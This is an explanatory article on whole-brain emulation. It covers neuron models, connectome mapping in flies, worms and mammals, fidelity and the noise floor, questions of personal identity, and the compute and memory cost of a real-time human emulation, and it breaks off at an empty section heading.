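# Running a Human Mind in Silicon in Real Time, and Whether It Would Remain the Same Person

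## What it means to run a mind on a computer

Whole-brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is the idea of copying the working structure of one particular brain into a computer program and then running the program, so that it thinks and behaves as that brain would. Nobody has yet done this for a human, or completely for any other animal. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

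### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A typical neuron has a tree of input branches (dendrites), a cell body, and one long output fibre (the axon), which splits many times before it ends. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. When that voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels the length of the axon. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so most of the information is in their timing and frequency. Neurons in the human cortex commonly fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, and 10 or 20 times a second or more when something engages them.

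An axon meets another cell at a synapse, usually a tiny gap. An arriving spike releases a chemical into the gap, and the chemical raises or lowers the other cell's voltage, strongly or weakly depending on the synapse. The usual estimate for the whole brain is 100 trillion synapses, which is probably too low. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and the best count for just the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is 164 trillion.

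With use, synapses strengthen or weaken, new ones grow, old ones disappear, and neurons become easier or harder to excite. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and most think that learning and long-term memory depend on them. What a person knows and remembers is therefore probably stored largely in the pattern and strength of their synapses, so an emulation has to reproduce both accurately. If its synapses never changed, the emulation might recall the past well enough but would form no lasting new memories.

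Substances such as dopamine also alter the behaviour of whole populations of neurons, and hormones from the blood and non-neuronal cells called glia influence signalling. It is still unclear how much of this an emulation would need to include.

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation gives the same outputs because it goes through the same internal causes and effects, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". No program will track every molecule in a brain, so someone has to choose a level, such as whole neurons or the separate branches of each neuron. A claim to have emulated the brain applies only at that level.

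A language model trained on somebody's diary could pick up the writer's style and opinions well enough to fool a reader. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or find no memory of it. A vast number of different brains could have written the same diary, because it contains too little information to specify one. A million words of text take up about six megabytes, whereas storing a single byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes.

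The example slightly overstates the reliability of human memory. People also fill gaps with plausible inventions, and a faithful emulation would too, but it would invent what this particular person would have invented, and for the same reasons.

Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. In May 2026, Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 survey, told the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation, that large language models are in a sense brain simulators. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. They are not emulations under either usage.

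A "digital twin" is closer to emulation and easier to confuse with it. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build one of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will record their brain activity from outside the skull with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, and magnetoencephalography, which tracks the brain's magnetic fields to within about a millisecond.

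The plan would produce a model of how human brains respond, without a wiring diagram of anyone's brain. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds around 16,000 neurons, based on the sample described in Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, so each point in an image at that scale blends the activity of thousands of cells. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a bolder hypothesis that a model matched to both kinds of recording and to behaviour at once will be more detailed than either recording, and will rival what electrodes inside the brain could show. Even if that is right, the team will have trained the model across many people, and it will not contain the synapses that hold one person's memories.

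An earlier twin, of mouse visual cortex, was a neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings of mice watching films. It could predict how individual neurons would respond to kinds of images it had not been trained on. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), it could also infer some anatomical features of those neurons, so a statistical model can recover some structure. But its makers built a common core from several mice and retrained only the outer parts for each new animal, so most of what the model contains is general to mice rather than specific to one.

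### From a living brain to a running program

An emulation needs measurements of a particular brain. The work has four stages: preserving and scanning the tissue, inferring how each part behaves, running the model, and connecting it to a body.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then stacks the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Any recording of the brain's activity has to be made beforehand, while the animal is alive.

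Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe the whole sequence for one mouse. They showed the awake animal film clips and artificial patterns while using a microscope to record the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons, which carried a protein that glows when the cell is active. They then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. The cutting took twelve days, and staff monitored it around the clock so they could stop the machine if it began to lose sections. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices and produced two petabytes of data. Software traced the cells, and proofreaders have so far corrected the tracing of only some neurons.

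The second stage is hard because a wiring map leaves out most of what the wires do. An electron microscope shows a synapse's shape and position but little of its chemistry, which helps determine how strong the synapse is and how readily the neuron fires. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and can label proteins as well. In small animals, modellers can also tune their equations until the model's activity matches recordings from the animal. They can barely do this in people, because recording single neurons requires electrodes in the brain. One study during neurosurgery recorded about 100 neurons at a time for ten to twenty minutes.

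A human emulation would rely on rules worked out in animals to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Nobody has reliable rules like this. This looks like a deeper obstacle than scanning, because researchers can image fixed tissue for years. Recording from a living brain is more limited, since the brain scatters light and tolerates only so many electrodes.

To run the model, a computer repeats the same steps many times for each second of brain time. It computes each neuron's voltage from its inputs, determines whether the neuron spikes, and delivers any spike to every synapse on the neuron's axon. If the model includes plasticity, it also adjusts those synapses. Simulating a small animal's neurons takes little computing power. Schons points out that one chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the roundworm *C. elegans* has only about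 300. But no one has yet built a convincing emulated worm, which Schons blames on a shortage of data for setting the model's parameters.

Finally, the program needs a body, real or virtual. Something has to turn light, sound and perhaps hormone levels into signals that the model neurons can receive, and turn their activity back into movement or speech. Engineers can slow down a virtual room to match a slow simulation, but the simulation has to run in real time to hold a normal conversation with a living person.

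### How far scanning has come

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The roundworm's came first, in 1986. In 2024 a consortium published the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that the map was made from 21 million images. Maps of the entire fly nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the body, followed in 2026. One appeared in *Nature* in June, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*, and Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the male's in September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The male map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest so far by number of neurons, according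 to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Researchers have built working models from the fly data, but none models a complete fly.

Only fragments of mammalian brains have been mapped. The mouse sample contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and is roughly 0.2% of a mouse brain. The human sample is a piece of temporal cortex, half the size of a grain of rice, that surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, found about 57,000 cells in it, including some 16,000 neurons. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* puts it at one-millionth of a brain, with 150 million synapses. When the 2025 survey came out, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the human sample's neurons.

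Nobody has scanned a whole human brain at a resolution that shows synapses. *The BigBrainWarp toolbox for integration of BigBrain 3D histology with multimodal neuroimaging* describes a coarser scan, for which researchers cut the brain of a 65-year-old man into 7,404 slices and stained the cell bodies. The slices were 20 micrometres thick, about 500 times the thickness of the mouse slices, and they do not show the wiring.

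Labour has been the main obstacle to mapping larger brains. Correcting the female fly's brain map took 33 person-years, and at the same rate per neuron a human brain would need about 20 million. Better tracing software is quickly reducing the work. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping one mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost at least $7 billion. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, protein labels that give neurons distinguishable colours, and an automatic proofreader from Google. That is an advocate's estimate, and current projects aim to map only 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations within three to eight years and a human one in a few decades.

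### Three meanings of "identity"

Suppose engineers scanned a woman's brain and started a program that talked, joked and remembered like her. Her family would want to know whether her identity had survived, and they might mean any of three things.

They might be asking about personal identity, whether the program is the same individual as her, in the way that a woman of sixty is the same individual as the girl she was at six. They might be asking about continuity of experience, whether her stream of consciousness continued without a break from the old brain into the new hardware. Or they might be asking about her sense of identity, whether the program feels that it is her, regards her childhood as its own and finds nothing odd in its reactions.

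These do not always go together, even without computers. General anaesthesia interrupts experience, but hardly anyone thinks that a different person wakes up. Dementia can take away the feeling of being who one was, while family and the law go on treating the patient as the same person. If engineers started two programs from one scan, each would wake up convinced that it was the woman, with equally good reason. Yet two programs leading separate lives seem to be two individuals, and two individuals cannot both be her. Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from such cases, but a strong feeling of being a particular person does not settle whether one is that person.

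Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can probe a sense of identity with interviews and psychological tests. Continuity of experience presupposes that the program has any experience, and there is no agreed test for that. Personal identity depends on what one takes a person to be. The engineering literature offers little help, and Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey.

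An exact copy would make all three questions easier, but it would probably run far too slowly. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, it ran at 1/120th of the brain's speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. Even this model was heavily simplified. It had an average of 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain, and the researchers had extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan.

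Processors running models of this size spend most of their time moving data rather than doing arithmetic. The obvious way to speed them up is to reduce that data by cutting synapses, simplifying neurons or switching off plasticity. But neuroscientists expect a person's memories to be stored in synapses, and the person would need plasticity to form new ones. Changes that make an emulation fast enough to hold a conversation may therefore also change who the person is.

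## How much of the brain's detail must be kept

To speed up an emulation safely, engineers need to know which biological details they can drop, and nobody can yet list these for the human brain. The best evidence comes from flies, worms and small pieces of rodent cortex, where researchers can leave a detail out of a model and compare the result with the living animal.

### From point neurons to molecules

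Modellers can describe a neuron at several levels of detail, and each level costs more computing than the one before. Most large brain models use point neurons, usually the leaky integrate-and-fire kind. This reduces the cell to a single voltage, *v*, which changes according to

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = (v_0 - v) + g$$

Here *v*₀ is the resting voltage and *g* is the input that has recently arrived from other neurons. The term in brackets is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and τₘ sets how quickly. When *v* passes a threshold, the neuron spikes, its voltage resets, and it does not respond to input for a couple of milliseconds.

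In the fly-brain models described below, the resting voltage is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45 and τₘ is 20 milliseconds. An arriving spike adds 0.275 millivolts to *g* for each synapse it crosses, or subtracts the same amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory, and *g* then fades over about 5 milliseconds. Solving the equation shows that one synapse raises *v* by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 synapses must be active at nearly the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

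This model neuron fires at a steady rate when given a steady input, but many real neurons slow down or fire in bursts. In 2003 the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich published a model with a second variable, which tracks the cell's recovery from recent activity. With four adjustable numbers, it can imitate most of the firing patterns found in the cortex. But its variables do not represent particular molecules, so it cannot show the effect of a drug that blocks one type of channel in the membrane.

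The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, from their work on the squid giant axon, describe how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes. The spike follows from those currents instead of from a threshold rule. If the modeller treats the whole cell as one point, though, the voltage is still the same throughout the cell.

A compartment model divides the neuron into short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and computes the current that flows between neighbours. Inputs can then reinforce each other if they arrive close together on one branch, but not if they are scattered over the dendritic tree.

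The next level of detail below compartments is molecules, such as the packets of transmitter (the chemical signal) that a synapse releases. Release is partly random. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that synapses between one type of cortical neuron release transmitter for about half of the spikes that reach them in a slice of tissue, and for perhaps a tenth in a living animal. A model can imitate this by drawing a random number for each spike, without simulating any molecules.

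### What the wiring of a fly is enough for

The strongest case for simple neuron models comes from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons built from a map of a female fly's brain. Every neuron obeyed the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. Each connection's strength came from its number of synapses, and software predicted from the brain images whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The team adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and did not train the model.

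They tested the model mainly on feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fire in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, that motor neuron fired in only 1 run out of 100.

The team also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. Of the 11 types that triggered the motor neuron in the model, 10 made real flies extend the proboscis. Only 4 of the other 95 did. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, and guessing "no effect" for all 106 would have been right 92 times. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

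Some of the errors show what the model lacks. Its neurons are all silent until stimulated, so inhibiting one usually changes nothing. In real flies, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by inhibiting a neuron that suppresses it, and the model failed to predict this. It also failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can spread beyond the synapse.

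In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, showed a fly-brain model driving a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model had 139,255 neurons, the simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food, and Eon reported 91% "behavior accuracy". The 2024 study reported the same figure for correct predictions about neurons and reflexes, so it probably does not measure how closely the simulated fly moved like a real one. Nobody had scanned the body of the fly that supplied the brain map, so Eon had to decide which brain activity should cause which movement, and some of the lifelike behaviour may have come from those decisions.

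Training can hide even more. Within days of the release of the male fly's map in September 2026, software engineers were training it to play Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It is hard to learn much about the fly from this, since researchers had already made a simulated fly's body walk like a fly by connecting it to a roundworm's wiring and training the connection between them.

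A better test is to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour survives. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did this with a 172,433-neuron map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept Shiu's parameters and put the network into a simulated body, with fixed rules for its inputs and outputs. Across nine walled arenas, the simulated flies reached 95% of the odour sources. When the researchers gave each neuron different partners but the same number of connections, the flies reached 18%.

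The measured wiring clearly mattered, but one of the hand-written rules steered the fly by comparing the smell on its left and right. For this, the network supplied only a number for how attractive the smell was. The team also tested 15 pathways outside the body, and only seven behaved fully as expected. One failure involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers an emergency take-off. In a real fly, it drives its motor neuron partly through gap junctions, direct electrical connections that the map does not record. The pathway worked when the team added them by hand.

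A walking rhythm is weak evidence that a model has copied a particular nervous system, because many other networks would produce one too. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) modelled about 10,000 neurons from the male map that control the legs, and compared them with 40 rewired versions. In a search over settings, 19 of the rewired networks reached a stronger rhythm than the real one. The rewired networks were worse at coordinating opposing muscles so that one relaxes as the other contracts. The real network scored 0.31 for this, and none of the rewired ones scored above 0.15. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit its opponent.

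### What a model without plasticity cannot do

In the 2024 fly model and Eon's version of it, synapses never change. Such a model can react, and activity circulating in its network might hold information for a few seconds, but it cannot learn that an odour means danger. A human emulation of this kind could learn less than most people with severe amnesia, who can often still learn new physical skills without remembering the practice.

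Minnick and colleagues added a learning rule to their network. In a fly, each odour activates a small set of neurons called Kenyon cells. If something bad happens at the same time, dopamine weakens the synapses from those cells to neurons that make the fly approach. The team applied this rule to 8,377 connections. All 20 simulated flies reached the source of the odour before training, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it.

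But the simulated flies also learned to avoid the odour when the punishment signal came without it. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells. In the model, about two thirds of them fired with or without an odour, so punishment weakened their synapses in either case. When the team cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the Kenyon cells fired less, and the flies learned only when odour and punishment came together.

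The same overactive network had found 95% of the odour sources. It behaved correctly despite having the wrong internal activity, and the fault became obvious only when it had to learn. An emulation could similarly seem normal in a short conversation but form distorted memories from then on.

*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes another fly network with learning added. The model leaves out connections with fewer than five synapses and reverses the effect of 44 neurons. With these choices, it reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu and colleagues, although its neurons followed the same equations as those in their model. Fairly small decisions about how to interpret a connectome can evidently change what the model does.

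### How complex is one cortical neuron?

Point neurons may approximate human cortical neurons less well than they approximate a fly's small neurons, because a single cortical cell can have thousands of synapses spread over a large dendritic tree. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured the difference by training artificial neural networks to imitate model neurons, millisecond by millisecond. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, a network with a single hidden unit was enough.

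They then tried a detailed compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, one of the largest types of cortical neuron. Imitating it took a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels in each layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the network scored 0.991 at identifying the milliseconds when the model cell spiked. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers.

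Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let current into the cell only when the membrane around them is already excited, so neighbouring synapses on a branch can amplify each other. Without NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell. If the brain relies heavily on this effect, an emulation would have to record each synapse's position on the dendritic tree as well as its strength.

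The number of layers needed depends partly on the type of model, however. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model designed around the known parts of a neuron. It matched the same kind of cell with a few thousand parameters instead of millions, which is still many more than a point neuron has. Both models were fitted to simulated cells. The experiments show that a cortical neuron could perform complicated computations on its inputs, but not how much of a person's behaviour depends on those computations.

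### The worm, and signals outside the wiring

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the roundworm's wiring diagram, available since 1986, predicts what its neurons do. In 113 worms, they activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram.

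The simulation did worse than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons. Some neurons responded strongly to cells that should have had almost no influence on them, and many directly wired pairs showed no reliable effect. Choosing the best possible strength and sign for each connection helped, but the match remained poor.

One reason is that the worm's neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift to cells they have no synapse with. Some of these signals take effect in under a second. In mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, the wiring diagram predicted the responses somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps which neurons could signal each other this way, a dense network with many more routes than the synapses provide. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

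Worm models have done best on narrow tasks. BAAIWorm (2024) combines detailed compartment models with a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards food. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that it includes only 136 neurons and models one kind of behaviour. Its makers had electrode recordings to check five of those neurons and inferred the rest from similar cells.

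The problem may be smaller for humans than for the worm, because few of the worm's neurons spike and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. But human brains also use neuropeptides, dopamine, serotonin and other neuromodulators, which can make the same wiring behave differently when a person is frightened, tired or in love. A model that left them out might be unable to change mood.

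There is much less evidence on glia. Zanichelli and colleagues list them, along with gap junctions and particular proteins, among the features whose importance is still poorly understood. If glia mainly keep conditions right for neurons, a few slowly changing numbers for each region might be enough to represent them. If they help to store memories, an emulation might need to model every glial cell. None of the fly models settles this. Minnick and colleagues' network happens to include 6,281 cells labelled as glia, but it treats them as ordinary neurons.

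### The noise floor

An animal's neurons fire somewhat differently each time it experiences the same event, such as watching a film clip. This variation is the noise floor. If an emulation differs from the brain by no more than this, recordings of neural firing cannot reveal an error in the emulation, and more precision may be wasted effort.

Small differences also grow quickly. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of the rat cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. Each of those neurons is very unlikely to fire in response, but there are so many that the small chances add up. The team calculated that this causes random fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts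 in a neuron's voltage, which carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because the exact timing of most spikes would be too unreliable.

Nolte and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a detailed model of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs already differed by more than half as much as in unrelated runs.

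They then removed the randomness and added one spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. The runs also eventually diverged after a pulse of current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. A digital model can easily introduce timing errors of that size by dividing time into steps. The odour-learning fly model above, for example, updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds.

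Spike timing sometimes matters. In the same model, input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, briefly overcame the chaos and produced spikes that were reliable to the millisecond. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found a similar result in mice touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Some of what looks like noise may therefore come from changes in the animal's movement or attention. If so, treating all of it as noise would allow the emulation too much error.

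*Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, a more recent experiment in awake mice, also suggests that an extra spike may be more than noise. When the researchers added spikes to a single neuron, the disturbance spread widely, and they could tell from the network's response where it had started.

The noise-floor test can also miss errors that always go in the same direction, which do not cancel out over time as random errors tend to. Suppose an optimised emulation made the neurons involved in fear 2% easier to excite. Ordinary variation would hide this in a single recording, but over several years it might make the person more anxious. A sensible standard would compare averages over many trials and check that the emulation varies as much as the brain does.

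An emulation might match the statistics of a brain's activity and the person's dispositions, meaning how they would tend to respond in a given situation. It cannot match the exact sequence of spikes that the brain would have produced, which the brain itself could not repeat either. A woman asked about her wedding on two different days will probably use different words and pause in different places, but she will describe the same wedding. If she is torn between two jobs, a good emulation of her could choose either one, provided it is about as likely to choose each job as she is.

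### Deciding whether an emulation is good enough

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a set of scales for deciding whether a model counts as an emulation, and they call a model that meets certain minimum requirements on those scales a "minimal brain emulation." The table below gives the two ends of each scale and shows where the 2024 fly model falls, according to its published description.

| Feature | Least detailed | Most detailed | Shiu and colleagues' fly model |
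|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete, with verified synapses | Measured map |
| Neurons included | Small circuit | Roughly the whole body | About 91% of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections | None |
| Neuron model | Units with no spikes | Compartments | Point neurons |
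| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | Fine enough for spikes |

The fly model does well on wiring and coverage, and just passes the 90% of neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain", but it has no plasticity or neuromodulation. Zanichelli and colleagues also grade what a model can do, including how complex its behaviour is, how much personality it shows and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years.

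A model could meet all the minimum requirements and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate measurement of how well the model's predictions match the biological brain. The field has no standard test of faithfulness. They want one that covers ordinary activity, behaviour in a body, and the effects of deliberate disturbances, such as silencing a group of neurons.

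A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang, an engineer at Warwick, uses a "measurement-defined emulation scale" for brain models. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the scale ranks a model's achievable fidelity by how detailed and complete the measurements behind it are and whether researchers can keep updating them, more than by its number of neurons. By this standard, a model with 86 billion neurons and guessed wiring could rank below a much smaller one with careful measurements.

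The review is mainly about digital twins of living patients. Doctors could correct these twins with new scans, which would not be possible for an emulation made from a destructive scan.

### A human brain, or this person's brain

A model can reproduce how human brains work in general without reproducing any particular person's brain. It might see, speak and feel fear as people normally do, but have none of that person's memories.

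Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet worms behave much alike. Someone modeling a typical worm could probably ignore many of these differences. But a person's memories are likely to lie in the kind of detail that varies between individuals.

The results from Guan and colleagues suggest that a general test could easily miss the loss of a memory. When they swapped inputs among neurons that drive the same muscle group, the network kept 81 to 96% of its coordination, so walking depended little on which of those neurons received which input. If the exact arrangement had stored a memory, the swap could have destroyed it and the legs would still have moved normally.

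Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies stored everything they learned about the odour in 8,377 connections, or about 0.07% of the 11.75 million in the network. A copy could reproduce more than 99.9% of the connections perfectly and still lose that memory. It would walk, avoid walls and find food as well as before, but it would head straight for the odour the original had learned to avoid.

None of the studies described here tested a fly model for this kind of fidelity to an individual. The brain map came from one dead fly, and Shiu and colleagues checked their predictions on other flies. A direct test would be to train a fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain, and see whether a model built from the scan avoided the same odour without further training.

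For a human emulation, the equivalent would be a memory that only one person has. An engineer could remove weak synapses, or replace groups of similar neurons with an average one, and show that the emulation still sees, speaks and reasons normally. Those tests would reveal little about whether it still remembered the person's first day at school.

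## What one second of brain activity costs to compute

The cost of running a brain model depends less on the neurons than on how the program handles the synapses, which outnumber them by more than a thousand to one. One way to see this is to count operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. If the emulation keeps pace with a living brain, the computer must perform this many every second:

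$$C = N c_N + S f c_S$$

Here *N* is the number of neurons and *c*_N is the number of operations each neuron needs per second. *S* is the number of synapses, *f* is how many times a second the program updates each synapse, and *c*_S is the number of operations per update.

A time-driven program updates every synapse at every time step. A step usually lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so *f* is 10,000. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, so *f* is the average firing rate. For the whole human brain, one spike per neuron per second is a reasonable round figure.

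### Counting the operations

Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3×10¹⁴ to 3×10¹⁵ operations per second. A single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, because the program has to track every type of ion channel. With five compartments per neuron, which may be enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other, the total is roughly 10¹⁷ to 5×10¹⁷ operations per second. With a thousand compartments per neuron, which some detailed models use, it would approach 10²⁰.

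Each synapse takes little computation, but a time-driven program has to make 10¹⁸ updates a second to cover 100 trillion of them. Even at two operations per update, that is 2×10¹⁸ operations a second, several hundred times as many as the point neurons need. Many real synapses also weaken or strengthen for a second or so after heavy use. Modellers usually represent this as a pool of transmitter that each spike depletes and that then refills. Updating the pool takes around eight operations per step, which raises the total to 8×10¹⁸.

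An event-driven program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, which happens 10¹⁴ times a second. If the synapse has a fixed strength, the program looks the strength up and adds it to the receiving neuron's input. If the synapse has a pool, it must also calculate how far the pool has refilled since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations, mostly to compute exponentials. Each update therefore takes about twelve times as many operations as a time-driven one, but there are 10,000 times fewer updates.

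| Operations per second | Point neurons, fixed synapses | Five compartments, synapses with pools |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3×10¹⁴ to 3×10¹⁵ | 1×10¹⁷ to 5×10¹⁷ |
| Synapses, time-driven | 2×10¹⁸ | 8×10¹⁸ |
| Synapses, event-driven | 2×10¹⁴ | 1×10¹⁶ |
| Total, time-driven | 2×10¹⁸ | 8×10¹⁸ |
| Total, event-driven | 5×10¹⁴ to 4×10¹⁵ | 1×10¹⁷ to 5×10¹⁷ |

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 1.74 exaflops, or 1.74×10¹⁸ operations a second, in 2024. The detailed model would need nearly five times that speed if it were time-driven, but 8 to 30% of it if it were event-driven. The simple event-driven model would need less than 1%.

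With the figures in the table, event-driven synapses cut the detailed model's total 15-fold to 60-fold, less than the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues expect even for this model. The voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the program still has to update every neuron at every step, and these updates then account for more than 90% of the arithmetic.

The synaptic figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the number of synapses and the average firing rate are both uncertain. The table also omits long-term plasticity. A rule that adjusts a synapse's strength whenever a spike arrives might add another 100 operations per event, or 10¹⁶ a second. That is small compared with the computation that detailed neurons need, but the rule would need a lot more memory.

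### Storing the synapses

A program can describe a simple synapse in eight bytes: four to identify the receiving neuron, two for the strength and two for the delay before the spike arrives. For 100 trillion synapses that is 0.8 petabytes, or 800,000 gigabytes. Each neuron, modeled as five compartments with four variables each, takes about 80 bytes. That adds 7 terabytes for the whole brain, less than 1% of the total.

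El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory attached to its processors, so the simple synapses would fill about 15% of it. Simulating synapses that can learn also requires storing their recent activity, and perhaps ongoing chemical changes. At 32 bytes each, they would take 3.2 petabytes, or about 60% of the memory. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, even the simple ones, at eight bytes each, would not fit.

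The largest models save memory in a way that would not work for emulating a particular person. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes (separate computers), which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. The team also developed a method that avoids storing synapses. Whenever a neuron spikes, a random number generator recreates its connections from the same starting number, so they are identical every time. In a test on less than 1% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original.

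The method works because the model's synapses are drawn at random from a statistical distribution and never change. An emulation would have to store each of the person's synapses individually and update them as the person learned.

### The memory wall

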